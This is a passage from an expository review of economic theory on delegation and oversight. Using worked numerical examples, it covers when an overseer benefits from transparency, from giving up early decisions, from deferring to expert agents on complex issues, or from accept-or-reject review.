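| Bias | Share needed, opaque | Overseer's loss | Share needed, transparent | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0 | 0.0417 | 0 | 0.0417 |
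| 0.130 | 2.2% | 0.0423 | 3.8% | 0.0423 |
| 0.150 | 10.1% | 0.0453 | 16.7% | 0.0454 |
| 0.175 | 18.4% | 0.0498 | 28.6% | 0.0504 |
| 0.200 | 25.2% | 0.0553 | not worth giving | 0.0556 |
| 0.250 | not worth giving | 0.0556 | not worth giving | 0.0556 |

The two losses are equal at a bias of 1/7, or about 0.143. Between 1/8 and 1/7 the overseer does better by showing the agent what she knows, and above 1/7 she does better by keeping it to herself. This fits Gailmard and Patty's conclusion that she will sometimes, but not always, choose transparency voluntarily. Where transparency helps, it reduces her loss by only a few hundred-thousandths. At larger biases it increases her loss by much more, though the increase is still small.

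Transparency can also leave the overseer less well informed. Delegation stops benefiting her at a bias of 0.196 when the agent can see her signal, and at 0.201 when he can't. Between those values, an overseer who must reveal her signal doesn't delegate and so gets none of the agent's information, while one who can keep it private still delegates to get that information.

### Honesty at any bias

The condition for honesty depends on how the overseer interprets the agent's decision. So far, she has taken any decision of 2/3 + *b* or above as evidence of a high signal. If she set a higher threshold, an agent with a low signal would find it harder to pretend that his signal was high.

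*Sequential Decision Making and Information Aggregation in Small Networks* (Patty and Penn, 2014) studies small groups of people who make decisions of different weight in sequence. Gailmard and Patty apply a result from that paper to their own model: the overseer can always find a demand that works. For any level of agent bias and any share of authority above zero, the overseer can hold beliefs that make honesty an equilibrium.

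The reason is that an agent with a high signal loses more by being disbelieved than an agent with a low signal gains by fooling the overseer. Suppose she believes that an agent's signal was high only if his decision exceeds the one a high-signal agent prefers by some amount *e*. If an agent with a high signal falls short and she disbelieves him, her decision ends up *b* + 1/4 below the one he wants instead of *b* below, which increases his loss from her decision by *b*/2 + 1/16. An agent with a low signal gains only *b*/2 − 1/16 by fooling her, and he would have to exceed his own preferred decision by 1/3 + *e*. There is always some value of *e* that the agent with the high signal will accept and the other will not.

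However, the overseer bears the consequences of the agent's decision. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the agent has 1 per cent of the authority. To convince her that his signal was high, he has to exceed his own preferred decision by about 2.6, although the state lies between 0 and 1. She then learns his signal with certainty, but her expected loss is about 0.085, compared with 0.0556 if she had ignored him and 0.0833 if she had no information at all.

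Reducing the agent's share doesn't solve this, because the less authority he has, the more extreme his decision must be. As his share approaches zero, the overseer's loss approaches *b*/4 + 1/96. At a bias of 0.15, this limit is 0.0479, which is lower than her loss from ignoring him but higher than her loss from giving him a tenth of the authority and taking his decision at face value. When the bias is above 13/72, or about 0.181, the limit is higher than her loss from ignoring him.

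Gailmard and Patty conclude that the overseer never gains by demanding exaggeration, which is slightly too strong because their formula for the smallest effective demand leaves out a term of −1/3. With the term restored, a mild demand helps a little. At a bias of 0.15, she can give the agent 7 per cent of the authority instead of 10.1 per cent and ask him to exceed his preferred decision by 0.074, which lowers her loss from 0.0453 to 0.0452. The bias at which delegation stops benefiting her rises only from about 0.201 to about 0.203, and the conclusion about strongly biased agents still holds.

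### Giving up the first of two decisions

An overseer who faces the same question repeatedly can divide authority over time. Gautier and Paolini (2007), in *Delegation and Information Revelation*, study an overseer who must make two decisions that depend on the same fact. She can keep both and ask the agent for advice, or let him make the first and learn from his choice before making the second herself. The model rules out contracts that reward or punish him for his choices, so she can offer him only control over decisions.

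Suppose the patient needs treatment in each of two years. The right number of sessions is the same in both years and is either 10 or 20, with equal probability. The doctor knows the right number and wants to provide six more than that.

His advice is worthless to her because his bias is more than half the gap between the two numbers. He would always claim 20, so she ignores him and books 15 each year. She is off by five both times, for a total loss of 25 + 25 = 50.

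Now suppose he decides the first year. If he chooses what he likes best, he prescribes 16 or 26, and she works out the right number and books it for the second year. Her total loss is 6² = 36. When the right number is 10, he could try to fool her by prescribing 26 in the first year, ten more than he wants. That would add 100 to his first-year loss and reduce his second-year loss only from 36 to 16.

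In this example, she gains from delegating only because she learns from it. With just one year, she would lose 36 by letting him decide and 25 by guessing. If she let him decide both years, she would lose 72.

The doctor's first-year prescription is informative without exaggeration as long as his bias is no larger than the gap between the two numbers, whereas honest advice requires a bias of at most half that gap. When the two numbers are equally likely, the overseer does best by letting him make the first decision if his bias is between 0.5 and about 0.71 of the gap, which here is between 5 and about 7.1 sessions. She can ask him instead if the bias is smaller, and if it is larger, she loses more from his first-year decision than she gains from the information.

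A bad equilibrium is also possible in this example. Suppose the doctor prescribes 16 whatever she needs, and the patient would take a prescription of 26 as proof that she needs only 10. When she really needs 20, he loses 100 in the first year by prescribing 16. She learns nothing and books 15 for the second year, so he loses another 121. If he prescribed 26 instead, she would book 10 the next year, and he would lose 256. He therefore prescribes 16, and she never discovers that her belief is wrong.

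The belief she holds in that equilibrium is hard to defend. A doctor who knew that she needed only 10 sessions would lose at least 100 by prescribing 26, whatever she did afterwards, whereas he loses only 1 by prescribing 16. She should therefore conclude from a prescription of 26 that she needs 20. The economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this reasoning into a general test called the intuitive criterion. Gautier and Paolini prove that, when the fact has two possible values, the only equilibrium that passes the test reveals the fact completely, with no more exaggeration than necessary.

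The test is weaker when there are more than two possible values. If the agent has to exaggerate to be believed, some equilibria remain in which he makes the same decision for several values, so the overseer learns only part of what the agent knows. Even partial information can make it worthwhile for the overseer to give up the first decision.

She also has to commit in advance to taking the second decision herself. Otherwise the agent may hide what he knows in the first period, hoping that she will stay ignorant and hand him the second decision too. If she expects this, she won't give up the first one. (An agent who hopes to be reappointed has a different reason to disguise his first decision.)

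### An agent who needs an informed overseer

In the physiotherapy example, the patient gets the doctor's information by going through a first year of excessive treatment. *Information Acquisition in Repeated Relationships* (Gautier and Paolini, 2005) describes a case in which the overseer gets the information without any loss. A company can choose a safe project or one of two risky ones. The shareholders want the first risky project in one state of the market, the second in the other, and the safe one if they don't know the state. The manager knows the state but always likes the first risky project best.

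If there is only one decision, the manager picks his favourite project regardless of the state, so delegating to him is worthless. If there are two decisions and the shareholders make the second, he has to consider how his choice will affect theirs. Suppose the market favours the second risky project, and the manager values his favourite at 10, the second risky project at 7 and the safe project at 2. If he picks his favourite in both states, the shareholders learn nothing from his choice and pick the safe project next, so he gets 10 + 2 = 12. If he picks the second risky project, they learn the state and pick it again, so he gets 7 + 7 = 14. He therefore picks the project the shareholders would have picked if they had known the state, and they get the best project both times.

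A longer relationship makes it easier to get the manager to reveal the state. If he valued the second risky project at only 5 and there were two decisions, he would earn 12 by hiding the state and 10 by revealing it, so he would hide it. With three decisions, he would earn 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 by hiding it and 15 by revealing it, so he would reveal it.

Asking the manager for advice doesn't work as well as letting him make the first decision, even in a long relationship. A manager who only sends messages can sometimes falsely claim that the market favours the project he prefers, as long as he does this rarely enough that the shareholders still act on his claims. When he makes the first decision himself, he can't mislead them without also choosing a project.

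All of this depends on the manager disliking the safe project. If he were always better off keeping the shareholders ignorant, he would reveal nothing, and they would have no reason to give up control. Gautier and Paolini suggest that corporate acquisitions may be an example of the case where he wants them informed. Shareholders let a manager buy a first company in an unfamiliar business because they lack the knowledge to judge it, then examine a second purchase in the same field more closely because they have learned from the first.

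The overseer in these models knows the agent's bias and wants to learn the facts. An early decision can also help an overseer who is unsure of the bias. Li (2022), in *Incentives, Information, and Dynamic Games*, analyses a two-period relationship with an agent whose bias is unknown. The more actions the overseer allows him, the more likely she is to learn his bias. In environments where it is best for her to learn it for certain, she should allow him more actions in the first period than in the second.

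People may read decisions less carefully than these models assume. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Kariv and Schotter, 2010) reports a laboratory study in which subjects could learn from either their predecessors' actions or their predecessors' advice. The two were equally informative in equilibrium, but subjects followed advice more readily than they copied actions, and they did better with advice. The study doesn't test the models directly, because it had no overseer reviewing a biased agent. But it gives some reason to doubt that an overseer who gives up part of a decision will make full use of what she sees.

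## When the agent knows many things the overseer does not

In all the models so far, the agent knows only one thing the overseer does not, such as a number or a signal. Once the overseer works out what it is, she knows as much as the agent does. Callander objected that real expertise is rarely so easy to pass on. A legislator who reads an agency's pollution rule and knows exactly what the agency wanted from it still doesn't know what a rule half as strict would have done.

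Glick and Myers (2012), in *Mimicking and Modifying*, illustrate the difference with a governor who wants to raise the share of residents with Medicaid coverage by 10 per cent. A neighbouring state raised spending by 5 per cent, and coverage there rose by 7. If that two-point gap holds at every level of spending, the governor should raise spending by 8 per cent and can be certain of the result. But the next people to enrol might be young adults who are cheap to insure, or people who are hard to reach. In that case, the neighbour's experience is a good guide to the effect of a 5 or 6 per cent increase, but a poorer guide to the effect of an 8 per cent increase.

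### Outcomes along a random path

Suppose a legislature wants to bring pollution down to a target. Under the current rule, pollution is 2 units above it. The action is how much stricter to make the rule, from 0 upwards, and the outcome is how far above the target pollution ends up. The legislature dislikes pollution below the target as much as pollution above it, because needlessly strict rules are expensive. The agency that drafts the rule is more lenient toward industry and wants pollution to end up *b* units above the target.

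We can get from actions to outcomes by starting at the current rule and tightening it in steps of 0.01. Each step lowers pollution by 0.01, and then a coin toss moves it up or down by 0.1. After 100 steps, pollution has fallen by 1 on average. The coin tosses mostly cancel, but they typically leave the outcome about 1 away from that average. Some steps raise pollution overall, as a stricter rule might if firms switched to a fuel it didn't cover.

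Brownian motion is the jagged path that results as the steps become infinitely small. Physicists use it to describe a particle's movement over time. Here it gives the outcome of each possible action, and all the coins have been flipped before anyone decides anything. The drift, *μ*, is the average change in the outcome per unit of action, here −1. The variance, *σ*², measures how much randomness each unit of action adds, here 1. The agent sees the whole path, while the overseer knows only the drift, the variance and the outcome of the current rule.

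Now suppose she learns one more point, that an action of 1.4 produces an outcome of 0.3. She should expect an action of 1.5 to produce 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. She should expect 2.4 to produce −0.7, but with a standard deviation of 1, because her uncertainty grows with the distance from the point she knows.

If *σ*² were zero, the path would be a straight line, as in the standard model, and any known point would reveal the rest. The overseer in that model therefore needs an expert only if she doesn't know what the status quo produces. With a random path, she can know what the status quo produces and still need an expert.

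### When the overseer leaves the decision alone

Without the agent, the overseer has to weigh a better average outcome against more uncertainty. Her expected squared loss is the square of the expected outcome plus the variance. If she chooses an action *a*, that is

(2 − *a*)² + *a*,

which is smallest at *a* = 1.5. Her expected outcome is then 0.5 and her expected loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. She could aim for an expected outcome of 0 by choosing 2, but the extra variance would raise her loss to 2.

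Suppose instead that there is no upper limit on actions and that the agent picks the smallest action that produces his ideal outcome, *b*. Aybas and Callander call this the first-point strategy. The path drifts downwards for ever, so it is certain to reach *b*. The overseer sees the action and knows that it will produce *b*, which is not what she wants, so she has to decide whether to change the action.

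She shouldn't choose a smaller action. The path starts at 2 and has no jumps, and if it had reached *b* at a smaller action, the agent would have picked that action. So every smaller action leaves her with an outcome above *b*.

About larger actions she has learned nothing beyond the one point. If she goes further by a distance *d*, her expected loss is

(*b* − |*μ*|*d*)² + *σ*²*d*.

For a very small *d*, the move lowers the squared distance by about 2*b*|*μ*|*d* and adds *σ*²*d* of variance. It is worth making only if 2*b*|*μ*| is greater than *σ*². She therefore leaves the agent's choice alone if and only if

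*b* ≤ *α*, where *α* = *σ*²/(2|*μ*|).

Here *α* is 0.5. An agent with a bias of 0.3 gets the outcome he wants, and the overseer loses 0.3² = 0.09, against 1.75 if she decides alone. She knows that some action further along almost certainly has an outcome of 0. The path first reaches 0 at an average distance of 0.3 beyond the agent's choice, but the standard deviation of that distance is about 0.55. If she went 0.3 further, her expected loss would be 0.3, more than three times what she loses by accepting the agent's choice. Aybas and Callander call this response uncertainty, since she knows that a different action could be better for her but not which one.

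If the agent's bias is 0.8, the overseer will override him. Accepting his choice would give her a loss of 0.64, while adding 0.3 to it would bring the expected outcome to 0.5 and her expected loss to 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. She would override him even though accepting his choice is far better for her than deciding alone. If he expects her to add 0.3, he does better to name an action 0.3 smaller than the one he wants, and this leads to the same spiral as with the doctor who pads his prescriptions.

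The table shows what happens to an agent with a bias of 0.3 as the randomness of the path varies. The drift is −1 and the status quo outcome is 2 throughout.

| Variance, *σ*² | *α* | Loss deciding alone | Loss from accepting | Loss from the best override | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.09 | No override helps | Yes |
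| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.09 | No override helps | Yes |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.09 | No override helps | Yes |

In the top two rows, the overseer understands the subject well enough to improve on the agent's candid choice, so the agent won't choose candidly. It is unclear what she gets instead, because Aybas and Callander find it hard to characterise the other equilibria when the agent knows so much. If communication broke down completely at a variance of 0.4, she would lose 0.76. With a subject 1.5 times as complicated, she would lose only 0.09, provided that she and the agent play the candid equilibrium.

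When the agent knew a single number, the overseer gained from delegating only if she could promise to ignore what she learned from his decision. When he knows a random path instead and his bias is small enough, she gets the result of full delegation while keeping every right to override him. She needs no promise because she learns too little from his decision to improve on it. This is the opposite of the usual hope for review after the fact, which is that seeing the decision will let her check it. Callander presents the result as a solution to the commitment problem between legislatures and bureaucracies, and predicts that legislatures can delegate only sufficiently complex issues. The evidence he offers for this prediction is anecdotal.

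Commitment would still help the overseer when the bias exceeds *α*. At a bias of 0.8, she would lose 0.64 if she could commit to accepting the agent's decision, and 1.75 if she decided alone.

### Power and influence

Aybas and Callander distinguish an agent's influence, the extent to which his information shapes the decision, from his power, the extent to which the outcome favours him over the overseer. An agent who can credibly convey only whether a number is above or below 0.3 has some influence but no power, because the overseer then picks what is best for her. On the random path, an agent with a small bias has the most influence and power possible. The outcome is what he would choose if the decision were his alone, so he loses nothing, whereas the agent with one number to convey lost 0.0408 on average.

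Any action on the path could be the only one that produces *b*. If nothing the agent could say would lead the overseer to choose that action, both would sometimes get a worse outcome than necessary. To avoid this waste, he must be able to get her to choose any action on the path. But an agent who can do that will get her to choose his favourite. So the only equilibria that waste nothing are those in which he gets his way, and the overseer can take some power from him only by making worse use of what he knows. Aybas and Callander leave open whether she would want to, since every other equilibrium might waste so much of his knowledge that she is better off letting him have his way.

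### A limited range of actions

Many decisions have a natural maximum, such as the largest safe dose or the whole of a budget. A maximum allows the agent to get his way with a much larger bias than he could without one, even though it leaves him fewer actions to choose from and fewer facts to keep to himself.

If there is a maximum action, the path may never get down to *b* within the permitted range. The agent then picks the action with the lowest available outcome, which is also the best action for the overseer, even though the two still want different outcomes. The overseer sees only the action, so she can't tell whether the outcome is *b* or something above it. Going further might help her if it is *b*, but any change would hurt her if it is above *b*.

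The possibility that the action is at the path's lowest point deters the overseer most from going only a little further, because outcomes rise very steeply next to the lowest point of a Brownian path. A step of 0.01 from there would typically raise the outcome by about 0.16, as long as the permitted range extends well beyond the step. If the action had instead produced *b*, with *b* at 0.8, the same step would have reduced her expected squared loss by only about 0.006. A small override would therefore increase her expected loss unless she is nearly sure that the path has reached *b*.

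Aybas and Callander prove that for any bias between *α* and the status quo outcome, the overseer accepts the agent's favourite action if the range of actions is short enough. A larger bias requires a shorter range. If the agent prefers the status quo outcome to anything below it, no range is short enough, because he has no reason to propose any improvement the overseer would want.

With the same path as before and a maximum action of 0.79, the range of actions is short enough, on their figures, for her to accept an agent with a bias of 1.21, more than twice *α*. She therefore also accepts the agent with a bias of 0.8, whom she would have overridden when actions had no limit. The path reaches 0.8 within this range about 46 per cent of the time, and otherwise he picks the lowest point he can find. Her expected loss is about 1.30, compared with 2.25 if she decided alone under the same maximum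 and 1.75 if she decided alone with no maximum.

So an overseer can gain by capping her own options, as long as she can't lift the cap after seeing what the agent proposes. Law or physiology may impose such a cap. But the gain disappears as the bias grows. With a bias of 1.21, her expected loss under the same cap is about 1.78, slightly more than if she decided alone without a cap.

Among caps short enough for her to accept, both parties prefer the widest, because it gives the path more room to reach *b*. Oddly, both are therefore better off when they disagree about the best action than when they agree, because they agree only when the range contains nothing as good as *b*.

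The agent also has to know the outcome of every permitted action. Suppose actions had no limit, but he knew the path only up to 0.79 and recommended 0.79. The overseer would have no reason to think that outcomes beyond that point were bad, so with a bias above *α* she would go further.

### Telling the overseer about other options

Under a cap, the agent gets his way partly because his choice makes the alternatives look bad. He might make them look bad more directly by telling the overseer about them. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Matouschek, Callander and Lambert, 2021) studies an agent who can reveal the outcomes of as many options as he likes. The information is verifiable, so he can hide an outcome but can't misstate it.

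Their agent always wants the smallest option, like a contractor on a fixed fee who would rather do less work. Suppose doing nothing produces an outcome of 0, the overseer's ideal is 1, and each unit of job size raises the outcome by 1 on average, again with a variance of 1 per unit. On her own, the overseer would choose a job of size 0.5, with an expected outcome of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.75.

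If the contractor reveals only the job he recommends, she will accept it only if its outcome is within 0.5 of her ideal, by the same reasoning that gave *α*. His best option is to recommend the smallest job that produces 0.5. Her loss is then 0.25, because she gets the outcome she would have aimed for alone, but without the uncertainty. He gains nothing, because the recommended job is on average the same size as the one she would have chosen without him.

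The agent does better by showing the overseer a range of options than by showing her only one. He starts from doing nothing and continues through larger jobs until she will take the best one she has seen rather than try anything larger. Suppose outcomes climb to 0.3 and then fall to 0.26. If she goes further from 0.26, her best choice is to aim for 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The job that produces 0.3 also gives her a loss of 0.7² = 0.49, so he can stop revealing options there and she will accept it. Had he revealed only that job, she would have insisted on a larger one. If outcomes fall from the start, he need only show her the decline as far as −0.25 to persuade her to do nothing.

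Everything he tells her is true and relevant to her decision. It works in his favour because he chooses to stop at a point where larger jobs look unpromising. Matouschek and colleagues show that he is certain to do better in this equilibrium than in any where he only gives a recommendation. Revealing too much would hurt him, though, because she could then pick whatever suited her best.

In a presentation of the paper, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2020) reported that the overseer, by contrast, ends up worse off "more often than not" with this fuller advice than with no advice at all. She still wants it because it protects her from rare disasters. They concluded that people in her position would benefit from rules and norms requiring experts to keep their advice simple, which most advocates of transparency would not recommend. The argument depends on the facts being verifiable. If the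 agent could invent bad outcomes for the alternatives, he would have an incentive to do so, and she would have no reason to believe him.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Without a cap on actions, the overseer accepts the agent's choice only because squared losses make her dislike risk. Suppose instead that she minded every unit of distance equally, so that an error of 2 was twice as bad as an error of 1. At a bias of 0.3, going 0.02 further would cut her expected distance from about 0.30 to about 0.28, so she would do it. She would make some small move at any bias above zero, and the agent would stop being candid. With a short enough range, however, even an overseer who didn't mind risk would accept the agent's choice, because if the agent has picked the lowest point in the range, every other action is certain to be worse.

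The model also assumes that the overseer knows the bias. With unlimited actions she does not need the exact figure, because a small step further is worth taking only if the average bias, given the action she sees, is above *α*. If she is sure that the bias is below 0.5, she accepts. But suppose the bias could be either 0.2 or 0.8. The path has to pass 0.8 on its way to 0.2, so a very small action suggests the larger bias, and she would override it. She would then also override an agent with a bias of 0.2 who happened to find his favourite outcome early, which would give him a reason to misreport.

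Uncertainty about the bias can't keep an overseer from changing a recommendation the way uncertainty about the path can. Suppose the patient in the earlier examples knows that her doctor adds either nothing or two sessions to the right number, with equal probability. He prescribes eight, so she needs eight or six. Her loss is 2 on average if she accepts and 1 for certain if she chooses seven, so she chooses seven. She changes his prescription even though he knows both his bias and the state of her knee, and she knows neither. Aybas and Callander make this point about a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, in which the agent may or may not be biased. For her to accept the prescription, she must be unable to identify her best action, and the compromise must also be worse for her than accepting.

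One of their examples shows that a little hidden knowledge can be enough for the agent to get its favourite option. Suppose the options are whole numbers and the agent's favourite produces *b*. The overseer knows that either the next option or the one after it produces her ideal outcome, say with equal probability, and that every other option is terrible, with an outcome of 100*b*. If she accepts, her loss is *b*². If she guesses between the two, her loss is zero half the time and 10,000*b*² the other half, or 5,000*b*² on average. She therefore accepts, even though she knows which direction to move in and that her ideal is at most two steps away.

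The overseer's response also depends on the kind of random path that links actions to outcomes. On a Brownian path, she expects a larger action to bring the outcome closer to her ideal, so she is tempted to go further than the agent did. Aybas and Callander also consider a path that tends to return to the status quo outcome. There she expects a larger action to move the outcome part of the way back toward the status quo, so she accepts the agent's choice whenever his bias is smaller than the status quo outcome, with or without a cap. An overseer who didn't know which kind of path she faced would have trouble deciding whether her agent's preferences were close enough to hers to leave his choice alone.

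The agent and overseer could also play a different equilibrium, such as the babbling one. Even if he always reveals one of his favourite actions, what she learns depends on which one he picks. If he picked the largest action that produced *b* instead of the smallest, she would know that the path stayed below *b* for all larger actions. A small step further would then certainly take her below *b*, so she would have more reason to override him.

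There is a fairly good argument for expecting the first-point equilibrium, or one with the same outcomes. It passes Farrell's test of credible announcements, because an agent who already gets what he wants has nothing to announce. No equilibrium passes that test when the agent's knowledge is a single number. Aybas and Callander show that the first-point equilibrium's outcome is the only one that passes a related test. But both tests assume that the overseer reasons correctly about what she doesn't know.

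### An experiment with a random path

Glick and Myers tested whether people reason this way. Their 67 subjects played 100 rounds of a game in which they tried to get an outcome as close to zero as possible. In each round, a subject saw the number a computer player had chosen and the outcome it had produced, then chose a number. Copying the computer's number gave the same outcome. Any other number brought a new random shock, which tended to be larger the further the number was from the computer's. Subjects had handouts with charts showing how quickly this variability grew.

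The computer's outcome was on average either 10 or 20 away from zero, varying by up to 5 from round to round, and the variance per unit of movement was either 20 or 40. With a drift of 1, *α* is either 10 or 20. Each subject faced one of the four combinations. Subjects earned a fixed 10 dollars for turning up, plus 10 dollars minus the squared distance from zero in cents for one randomly chosen round. This gave them the same quadratic loss as the overseer in the theory.

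| Typical distance from zero | *α* | Best policy | Average excess movement, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Always copy | 2.17 |
| 10 | 10 | Copy about half the time | 0.67 |
| 20 | 20 | Copy about half the time | 4.78 |
| 20 | 10 | Never copy, move about 10 | 0.05 |

Subjects were about right on average when the variance was low, although individuals differed a lot. They moved too far when it was high, and the excess was statistically significant in both cases. Subjects who should always have copied did so only about 62 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds. In the two groups that should have copied in about half the rounds, subjects tended to copy either almost always or almost never.

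Risk aversion can't explain the excess, because a cautious subject would have copied more than the theory recommends. Glick and Myers think that people underestimate how much complexity limits the benefit of a large change, and that they have a general bias towards doing something. The mistakes cost little, which may partly explain why 100 rounds of practice didn't remove them. A subject who was 10 away from zero and moved by 2.17 when the variance was 40 would have lost about 48 cents on average. *Learning from others* (2015), the published version of the study, also reports that subjects adjusted to the uncertainty but departed from the best policy in important ways, especially in more complex situations.

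The subjects had an easier task than a real overseer, because the computer player had no incentive to mislead them and they saw its outcome instead of having to infer it. If a real overseer also tends to tinker with proposals on complex issues, an agent who expects this has a reason to distort his proposals on the very questions where the theory predicts he can safely be candid.

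## When the overseer can only accept or reject

Glick and Myers let their subjects respond to a decision with any number they liked. Many overseers can only accept or reject a decision, as when an appeal court affirms or reverses a ruling. Hu and Lei (2022) point out in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that boards of directors can usually reject a proposal but can't enact one of their own.

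Yes-or-no choices limit the overseer in two ways. If the agent's decision is a yes or a no, she learns from it only which side of some threshold the facts fall on. And if she has only a veto, she can't scale back a proposal that goes slightly too far.

### Projects above a line

Suppose a division manager knows a project's quality, a number between 0 and 1, and the overseer at headquarters considers every value equally likely. From each project she approves, the overseer gains its quality minus 0.5, so she wants to approve only projects above 0.5. The manager likes projects more than she does and proposes every project above 0.3.

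When he proposes a project, she can infer that its quality is between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65, so she accepts. This is a mistake when quality is between 0.3 and 0.5, which happens in 20 per cent of all cases and in two in seven of the projects she approves. She may know his standard exactly and still be unable to correct for it, because she receives no estimate of quality that she could adjust, and a project of quality 0.35 looks the same to her as one of 0.95.

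The mistakes do fairly little harm, though, because they all involve projects close to her own cutoff. Her average gain is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 per case. It would be 0.125 if she could see quality herself, and 0 with no agent.

Now suppose she wants only projects above 0.7. A proposal still implies an average quality of 0.65, so accepting would lose her 0.05 on average, and she rejects everything. Knowing that quality is above 0.3 doesn't help her. No project goes ahead, even though three in ten are good enough for her, and the manager loses too. Both would gain if he proposed only projects above 0.5, since those average 0.75. But if she accepted proposals on that understanding, he would also propose projects of quality 0.4.

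*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows the same pattern in a more general model, where the agent has only imperfect evidence about whether a project is good or bad. If the overseer would reject an average project, she follows the agent's recommendation as long as his bias toward approval is below some critical level, and rejects everything if it is above. If she would accept an average project, she follows his recommendation however biased he is, because a strongly biased agent recommends rejection only when the evidence is very bad.

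In this model, keeping the right to override never hurts the overseer. If she follows the agent's recommendation, the outcome is the same as if she had handed over the decision, and if she doesn't, she is better off. In the standard model, the right to override tripled her loss at a bias of 0.1 because the agent could shade his decision, which he can't do when the decision is yes or no.

Garfagnini and colleagues also consider an overseer who has evidence of her own and could require both parties to vote yes. She does worse under this rule than by taking the agent's advice, even though the rule sounds safer. The agent's yes then matters only when she also votes yes, so he can be less careful about giving it.

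### Deferring without a promise

In the standard model, full delegation requires the overseer to promise not to use what she learns. *Delegation without Commitment* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2017) shows that an overseer who has promised nothing and can reverse any decision will often let the decision stand.

In their model, an agent rules on a claim, such as a contract dispute, and the overseer affirms or reverses. Both the agent and the overseer see one fact, *x*, which might be how strongly the text of the contract supports the claim. Only the agent sees a second, *y*, which might be how credible the main witness was. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to uphold the claim when *x* + *y* is more than 1. The agent may be conscientious and decide as she would, or he may be biased, ignoring *x* and wanting to uphold the claim when *y* is above 0.5. If the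 final ruling is wrong by her standard, her loss is the distance between *y* and 1 − *x*, the value of *y* at which she would have been indifferent.

Suppose *x* is 0.6, so the overseer wants to uphold the claim if *y* is above 0.4, and she is certain that the agent is biased. If he rejects the claim, she knows that *y* is below 0.5, and she disagrees with him only if it is between 0.4 and 0.5. Reversing him would correct those decisions, but it would also uphold every claim with a worse witness, where *y* is below 0.4. Her average loss is 0.01 if she affirms his decision and 0.16 if she reverses it.

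If *x* is 0.9, the figures swap. The text strongly supports the claim, so a ruling against it is probably wrong, and she would lose 0.16 by affirming and 0.01 by reversing. She has no reason to object if the agent upholds the claim, so only surprising rulings are at risk of being reversed.

Repeating this calculation for all values of *x* shows that she defers completely whenever *x* is between 0.25 and 0.75, even to an agent she knows to be biased. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is conscientious, the range widens to about 0.21 to 0.79. These are the hard cases, where the right decision depends mostly on the fact she can't see.

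Outside that range, in equilibrium, the overseer reverses some surprising rulings but not all, and she reverses them more often the further apart her preferences and the biased agent's are. If she always reversed them, a biased agent would stop making them, because agents dislike being reversed. Any surprising ruling would then come from a conscientious agent, and she would want to affirm it.

Baker and Kornhauser find that when the overseer and agent deal with each other twice, she defers to him in more cases the first time, so that she can learn which kind of agent she has. The biased agent responds by sometimes imitating a conscientious one to keep his freedom for later. The imitation helps her in the first period, and if it works, she gives him more freedom in the second.

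As on the random path, she needs no promise because she knows too little to improve on the decision. The path's randomness was the reason in that case, but a large part of the reason here is that she can only reverse the decision entirely. If she could order a remedy between upholding the claim and dismissing it, she might well do so in close cases.

### Proposals made to survive a veto

In both models, the agent chooses between two answers. If he has more options, he can respond to the threat of a veto by proposing something else, which is how review can backfire.

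Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, study an expert agent who recommends a policy and an overseer with different goals who accepts or rejects it. They identify when review gives the agent an incentive to make what they call pathological choices. Review can then make the agent less accountable to the overseer's wishes, which can be reason enough to do without review entirely. Whether this happens depends on how far apart the two parties' goals are, how important the decision is and how uncertain they are about the right policy.

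A related model in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* (Turner 2022) gives explicit conditions under which an agent goes against his own information to avoid a reversal. In a simplified version that leaves out the effort the agent puts into carrying out a policy, an agency knows how much a pollution rule should be tightened. By the agency's standard, the right amount is 0, 1 or some larger number, say 1.5. The overseer always wants 0.6 less than the agency does. She sees the rule and can uphold it or strike it down. If she strikes it down, the tightening stays at 0 and the agency suffers some embarrassment.

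Suppose at first that the agency is candid. When 1 is right, it proposes 1. The overseer prefers 0.4, so her squared loss is 0.36 if she upholds the rule and 0.16 if she strikes it down. She therefore strikes down this moderate rule. When 1.5 is right, the agency proposes 1.5 and she prefers 0.9. Her loss is now 0.36 if she upholds the rule and 0.81 if she strikes it down, so she upholds the stricter rule.

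An agency that knows 1 is right will therefore propose 1.5. It would rather overshoot by 0.5 than have no tightening at all. The overseer understands this, but she can't tell an exaggerated 1.5 from an honest one. Suppose the right amount is 0 in 20 per cent of cases, 1 in 20 per cent and 1.5 in 60 per cent. Then one in four strict rules is exaggerated. She loses 0.57 on average by upholding strict rules and 0.65 by striking them down, so she upholds them all.

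The overseer's expected loss over all cases is 0.53. If she had no power of review, the agency would be candid and her loss would be 0.36. The veto never blocks anything in this equilibrium. Its only effect is to make the rule stricter than either party wants in one case out of five.

If strict rules are right less often, the overseer would lose too much by upholding them all. Suppose 1 and 1.5 are each right in 40 per cent of cases. When 1 is right, the agency now exaggerates three times in seven and otherwise proposes 0, and the overseer strikes down some of the strict rules she sees. Her expected loss is 0.46, the same as if she struck down everything, and more than the 0.36 she would lose with no review. With these aims and these three policies, review makes her better off only if 1 is the right amount in more than about 69 per cent of the cases that call for any tightening.

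A more moderate equilibrium is possible in theory. The agency could propose 1 both when 1 is right and when 1.5 is right, and in the first version of the example the overseer would accept. But this works only if she would reject a proposal of 1.5, and she would do that only if she took it as a sign that 1 may well be the right amount. The intuitive criterion rules out that belief, and therefore the equilibrium, because an agency that knew 1 was right would already be getting its ideal rule and could never gain by proposing 1.5.

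An agency that goes against its information doesn't always hurt the overseer. If the strict option were 3 instead of 1.5, an agency that knew 1 was right would rather propose nothing than exaggerate, because exaggerating would overshoot by 2. Between those two options, the overseer would have made the same choice. The table shows Turner's equilibria and how each affects the overseer, calculated from the same squared losses.

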